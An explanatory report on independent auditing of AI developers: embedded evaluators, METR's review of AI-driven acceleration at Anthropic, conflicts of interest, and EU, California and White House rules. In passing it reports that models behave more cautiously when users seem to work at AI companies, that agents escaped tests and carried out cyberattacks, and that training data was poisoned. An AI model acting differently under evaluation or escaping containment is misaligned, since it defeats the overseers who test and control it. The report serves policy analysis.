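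Chiodo expects evaluators who work inside the company, sharing an office and Friday drinks with the staff, to become reluctant to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

Embedding evaluators in an AI company may even affect how the models behave. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator who tests a model from a company account may therefore see slightly better behavior than a customer would, so embedded teams should repeat some tests while posing as ordinary users.

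### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative result so far came from a study that Anthropic agreed to before it made the September commitment. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by analyzing internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewing employees.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from interviews and informal polls, so it reflects their impressions more than their output.

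METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

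Someone who had read only the public report could not have made that comparison, so deeper access helped. But the study measured the speed of development and didn't test whether the training data was clean or whether a particular training run had produced a dangerous behavior.

Readers also have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the argument has gaps, but they cannot judge whether the hidden evidence would persuade them. METR considered much of that evidence open to more than one interpretation, so a second opinion would be more valuable,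 but the redactions make it harder to get one.

### Why companies withhold information

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

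Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report on similar grounds. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

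The argument is plausible for a research method that competitors could copy. It also suits the company, because the same details may be valuable trade secrets, and an outsider can't tell which concern led to a given redaction. Anthropic has said it can't veto METR's findings or remove one merely because it is unfavorable. A company can still weaken a finding by removing the evidence for it, so METR's right to challenge redactions publicly is an important protection.

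OpenAI's September principles for assessors also include a period to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers often accept such a delay because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding concerns a company's judgment, such as a decision to ignore an alarm, which an attacker can't exploit in the same way.

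### Who pays the evaluators

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own money. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic that encourages other companies to use Anthropic's products, so a harsh assessment could hurt Accenture's own sales. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

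thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. A team that helps repair a model isn't well placed to judge the result independently, though Goodfire's help with training may well make models safer.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies. It does get free access to their models, and has disclosed that this and its need for continued access give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who best understand these systems have often worked with the people who build them.

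Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having the audited company pay. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods, but OpenAI still chose the assessors. METR is funded by donations, but it still depends on the companies it assesses, because one that dislikes its conclusions can decline to invite it back.

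## What rules require, and the case for and against requiring more

A developer can decline to invite METR back because few laws require it to give outsiders access. By December 2026, rules in Europe and the United States applied to every stage of the pipeline, but most only required companies to publish information or test their own work. Some campaigners want governments to require outside testing at every stage. Their case is strong that tests of the finished product miss some faults, but weaker that outside auditors are ready to find those faults.

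### Duties at each stage

| Stage | Duty | Who must comply | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Publish a summary of the training content (EU AI Act) | Developers of general-purpose models | No auditor, but the EU's AI Office can enforce the duty |
| Data | Describe the training datasets on a website (California's AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | No |
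| Data | Examine datasets for gaps, errors and bias (EU AI Act, from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually not |
| Training | Keep documents on training and testing (EU AI Act) | Developers of general-purpose models | The AI Office, if it requests them |
| Model | Run adversarial tests and reduce systemic risks (EU AI Act) | Developers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office may, and a voluntary code often calls for outside evaluators |
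| Model | Publish and follow a safety framework (California's SB 53) | Large developers of the most advanced models | No |
| Training and deployment | Monitor models and have an outsider assess the controls (White House accord) | Six companies, voluntarily | Yes, an evaluator the company chooses |
| Product | Ensure accuracy, robustness and security (EU AI Act, from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually not |
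| Product | Undergo child-safety audits (California's SB 1119) | Operators of companion chatbots | Yes |
| Operation | Report critical safety incidents (California's SB 53) | Developers of the most advanced models | The state receives the reports |

The European Union's AI Act covers earlier stages of the pipeline than other rules do. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, such as the one behind the retailer's chatbot, have had to document their training and testing, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The official template for the summary requires most developers to list the top 10 percent of scraped web domains by amount of content. The retailer could learn from this list that the model was trained on a particular news site, but it wouldn't learn about 250 planted pages on obscure sites.

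The Act adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must run and document adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but it doesn't have to do so for every model.

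A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Its safety chapter provides for full evaluations and for lighter tests at chosen points during development. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

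The Act's data quality rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also guard against poisoning. An amending law in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most providers will assess their own compliance. A refund chatbot probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer's main duty under the Act is to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

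### California's disclosure and auditor laws

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to describe their training data, including whether it contains personal information, copyrighted work or synthetic data. An auditor could learn that a developer used synthetic data, but not necessarily which model generated it.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, though they don't have to use any. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act) have similar laws. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

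Jefferson Public Radio also points out that SB 53 sets a high threshold for the incidents that developers must report. The break-in at Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so it may well have fallen below that threshold. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to more incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

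That month Newsom also signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets a state agency designate expert auditors as *independent verification organizations*. They may accept payment from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consider their ability to assess "an AI system or model in operation", and the minimum criteria don't mention training data or training methods. Under the law, no company has to hire one of these organizations.

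The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and that each report must describe the audit's scope and limitations. Newsom's order moved some of the deadlines earlier. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives a deadline of May 1, 2027 for the criteria that verification organizations must meet, and December 1, 2027 for key work on the registry.

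California does require outside audits in one narrow area. Under SB 1119, described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, operators of companion chatbots must undergo independent child-safety audits.

### Guidance from NIST and ISO

Companies can also follow voluntary guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that organizations identify, measure and manage risks throughout a system's life. Its companion guide to generative AI includes red teaming, data provenance and monitoring after release. The guidance covers nearly the whole pipeline, but nobody inspects the companies that claim to follow it.

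ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, does allow for an outside check. A certifier examines whether a company has a working management system for AI, including procedures for data, development and operation. The certificate covers those procedures and does not rate any model. The retailer could be certified even if its chatbot still granted improper refunds, as long as the company had a sound process for finding and correcting such faults.

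### The White House accord and what may replace it

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and deployment, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
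- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord covers training in its first layer, but it concerns a company's controls and doesn't require anyone to test the training data. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI audits objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence means. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. The gap Desai describes is real, even though her firm would benefit from stricter rules about who may audit.

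The federal government also reviews some models before release, under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order in June. The framework was still confidential in September, when a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it. While it remains secret, outsiders can't tell which stages the review covers.

California may go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on November 18, Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". The panel also wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*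 lists other proposals, including licensing auditors and shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These proposals are not yet law, and the legislature could not take up new bills until December 7.

Congress could limit such laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, originally would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the past year's attempts to override state AI laws had come from executive actions rather than statutes.

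### Four premises

AI Now Institute's *Regulate AI Throughout the Entire Life Cycle of Development* makes the broadest demand. The institute, a research and advocacy group, wants states to require independent testing from data collection to deployment, and to give enforcement agencies enough staff to oversee it all. The case for such a requirement depends on four premises:

1. Harms arise at every stage.
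2. Tests at later stages miss some of them.
3. Developers won't test enough unless the law makes them.
4. Outsiders can test well enough to justify the cost.

Even if all four are true, governments might do better with a different remedy, such as making companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Who controls the risk

Illegal images in training data, agents that escape a test and faulty servers are enough to support the first premise. The dispute is about who should answer for such harms. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), by the federal agency NTIA, reports on public comments about AI accountability. One commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, argues that regulators should focus on the companies that deploy AI. Those companies decide whether the same model answers questions about sofas or helps a doctor choose a treatment, and that choice can matter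 more than anything the developer did.

That argument doesn't work for harm that occurs before anyone deploys the model. No customer of OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The argument also leaves the retailer responsible for training data it can't see. If a law required the retailer to certify that data, the retailer would ask the developer for a letter of assurance and file it, and nobody would do any more testing than before.

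Many of NTIA's commenters wanted each company to be responsible for the part of the pipeline it controls. NTIA agreed that responsibility should be shared, and wanted developers to tell deployers what a model is for and deployers to report back on what happened in use. The AI Act already requires part of this exchange. Developers must give downstream companies information about a model's abilities, its limits, and where its training data came from.

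Roles can also change. If the retailer fine-tunes the model on old chat logs, it becomes a developer in that respect and should test the result. So the first premise supports giving duties at each stage to the companies that control that stage, but not making every company test the whole pipeline.

### Why drug regulators visit the factory

Both theory and experiment support the second premise, that late tests miss some faults. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, conclude that auditors must examine "the process, not just the product". They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where regulators oversee the whole process because nobody can judge safety from the final result alone. They also recommend audits during training, because a model's abilities may grow suddenly and later safety training may hide some of them.

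The comparison with medicines holds only in part. Drug regulators rely heavily on trials of the finished drug, and they inspect factories partly because batches can differ. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so this reason for inspection doesn't apply to the weights themselves. It does apply to some extent once the model is in use, because developers keep updating models and different servers can run the same weights differently. Checking how a company makes and delivers each version therefore serves roughly the same purpose as inspecting a drug factory.

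A critic can also reply that upstream checks miss faults too. Reviewers of OpenAI's reward signals might have approved the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, while a good test of the finished model could have exposed the sycophancy. For that fault, requiring better final tests would be less burdensome than requiring upstream checks.

The second premise is therefore strongest for evidence that later disappears or cannot be recovered from the weights, such as the logs of a training run, the source of its random numbers and the original dataset. A law could require developers to preserve these records even if regulators inspect only a few of them. This would cost much less than a full audit of each stage, though it would also catch fewer problems.

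### Whether companies will test without a law

A developer pays the full cost of a test but suffers only part of the harm if it skips the test, so it has a reason to test too little. Outsiders also struggle to notice when it does. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that an expert report commissioned by California found that developers don't always volunteer how they acquire data, test models before release or affect people afterward. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, made a similar point in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework."

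Companies have recently done more than the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access, and OpenAI introduced safety cases for training. Supporters of voluntary action could add that companies can adapt their arrangements faster than legislatures can amend laws.

These steps came after serious incidents and growing public alarm, so they don't show what companies will do when attention fades. The companies also keep considerable control over the terms. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that this control puts auditors under "soft pressure", CalMatters reported. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology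 develops.

Companies also object that outsiders could expose trade secrets or details useful to attackers. Manheim and colleagues respond that financial auditors see confidential accounts without publishing them. They would let evaluators work inside a company under confidentiality agreements, but would make the agreements public so that readers know what an evaluator may not reveal. SB 813 similarly lets verification organizations redact secrets from the annual reports they must file, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

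This reply addresses the concern about publication better than the concern about security. Each person who can copy a model's weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack. An auditor can reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers, and some audits, such as checking a dataset's license, don't require the weights at all.

### Box-ticking and false comfort

The fourth premise, that outsiders can test well enough, is the weakest. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, accepts in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most.

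The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because auditors lack objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a legislative hearing on the bill. The chamber's witness warned that a registry without such standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust.

A weak audit can lead to more harm than no audit if people trust it. Suppose 10 of 100 chatbots have the same serious fault, and an audit keeps three of them off the market but certifies the other seven. If customers use certified chatbots as much as they used the unaudited ones, the harm falls by 30 percent, from 10 units to 7. But if the certificate persuades customers to use them 50 percent more, the harm is 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 units, which is more than without the audit. A better audit would avoid this, as would explaining in the audit report how little the certificate means.

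A law that requires audits can also be too narrow. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits only for automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, so an employer can conclude that a tool is exempt because a manager makes the final choice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

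Manheim and colleagues add that fixed standards soon go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT was running on a new underlying model and could read and generate images, so a standard written for its launch would have missed much of what it could later do. A fixed limit can also become a target. If a rule permits a bias score of up to 0.20, a developer that has reached 0.19 has little reason to spend more on lowering it.

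They therefore call standards without a body to maintain them "actively harmful" and propose an audit standards board, with members from industry, government and the public, to keep revising them. Auditors would establish the facts and leave lawmakers to decide what to allow. For example, an auditor might report that a developer trained on copyrighted books, without having to decide whether that was legal.

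The board would also need audits that a company can fail. Suppose an auditor finds that the retailer's chatbot reveals other customers' orders, and an engineer fixes it that afternoon. Manheim and colleagues think the auditor should still report the fault. Otherwise the audit becomes another round of debugging, and the public never learns how the fault got past the company's own checks. They also consider it a bad sign if a company recorded no failures before the audit, because its own staff should have found some.

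The proposal relies on analogies with aviation, nuclear power, medicine and accounting, which don't show that a board would work for AI. Accounting already had a standards body when Enron collapsed in 2001, and Enron's auditor had approved its accounts. A board dominated by industry could also choose tests that its members already pass. California has adopted a limited version of the idea in SB 813, which is voluntary for developers. It requires a state agency to regularly revise its criteria and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

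Some testing methods are still immature, which is a reason to delay the requirements that depend on them, but not the others. Nobody can yet certify that a huge dataset contains no poisoned data. But a competent engineer can check whether a sandbox connects to the internet, compare images with lists of known illegal ones, or rerun old tests on the version that customers receive. A law could start by requiring checks like these, treat harder ones as experiments, and forbid anyone from advertising the experimental results as a guarantee.

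### What it costs a small company

Audit costs fall hardest on small companies. If a full audit cost $1 million, a developer at SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue, while a start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend half. Desai warns that if smaller firms can't afford the process, gaps will remain across the market. Large developers might welcome a rule that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

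A revenue threshold solves most of this problem, but it also exempts small companies whose products may be dangerous. Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024 partly because it regulated models by size instead of risk. A rule based on risk would cover a small company that sells medical advice and leave out a larger one that generates greeting cards, though regulators would have to decide which uses are risky.

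Different rules in each state would raise the cost further. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that this would be especially hard on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and doesn't measure what pipeline audits would cost.

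Regulators can lower the cost of auditing by accepting one audit for several purposes. SB 813 directs the agency to do this where feasible, so a company that has already paid for a similar audit may not have to start again. Newsom's panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund public computing. That would make audits more expensive, even though the plan is meant to increase their number.

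### Making companies pay for harm

Governments could let companies choose their own tests and hold them liable for the harm their systems cause. A developer that expected to pay for its agents' break-ins would have a reason to find the tests that prevent them, and a regulator wouldn't have to guess which ones work. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The case may show how far existing law allows governments to hold developers liable.

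Liability works best when victims know what happened and the company can afford to pay. Most people whose resumes ended up in CommonPool don't know it. A customer misled by a poisoned page would have trouble proving which of several companies was at fault. Records from each stage would help, so liability may work better if a law first requires companies to keep them.

Very large harms are a separate problem because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. It could save money by refusing to spend $300 million on a safeguard that removes the risk, even though the expected harm to others is more than three times that amount. Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap between the company's expected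 loss and the expected harm if insurers were willing to cover such a loss. Otherwise, there is a case for requiring the safeguard in advance.

Governments can also combine audits with liability. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by AI, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's account of the auditor laws, the exact meaning of this is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favor. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits. It may also tempt them to order narrow ones, since a thorough audit could find a fault that they fail to repair and that a plaintiff later uses against them. To reward careful testing, a court would have to consider which stages the auditor examined and what the company did with the findings.
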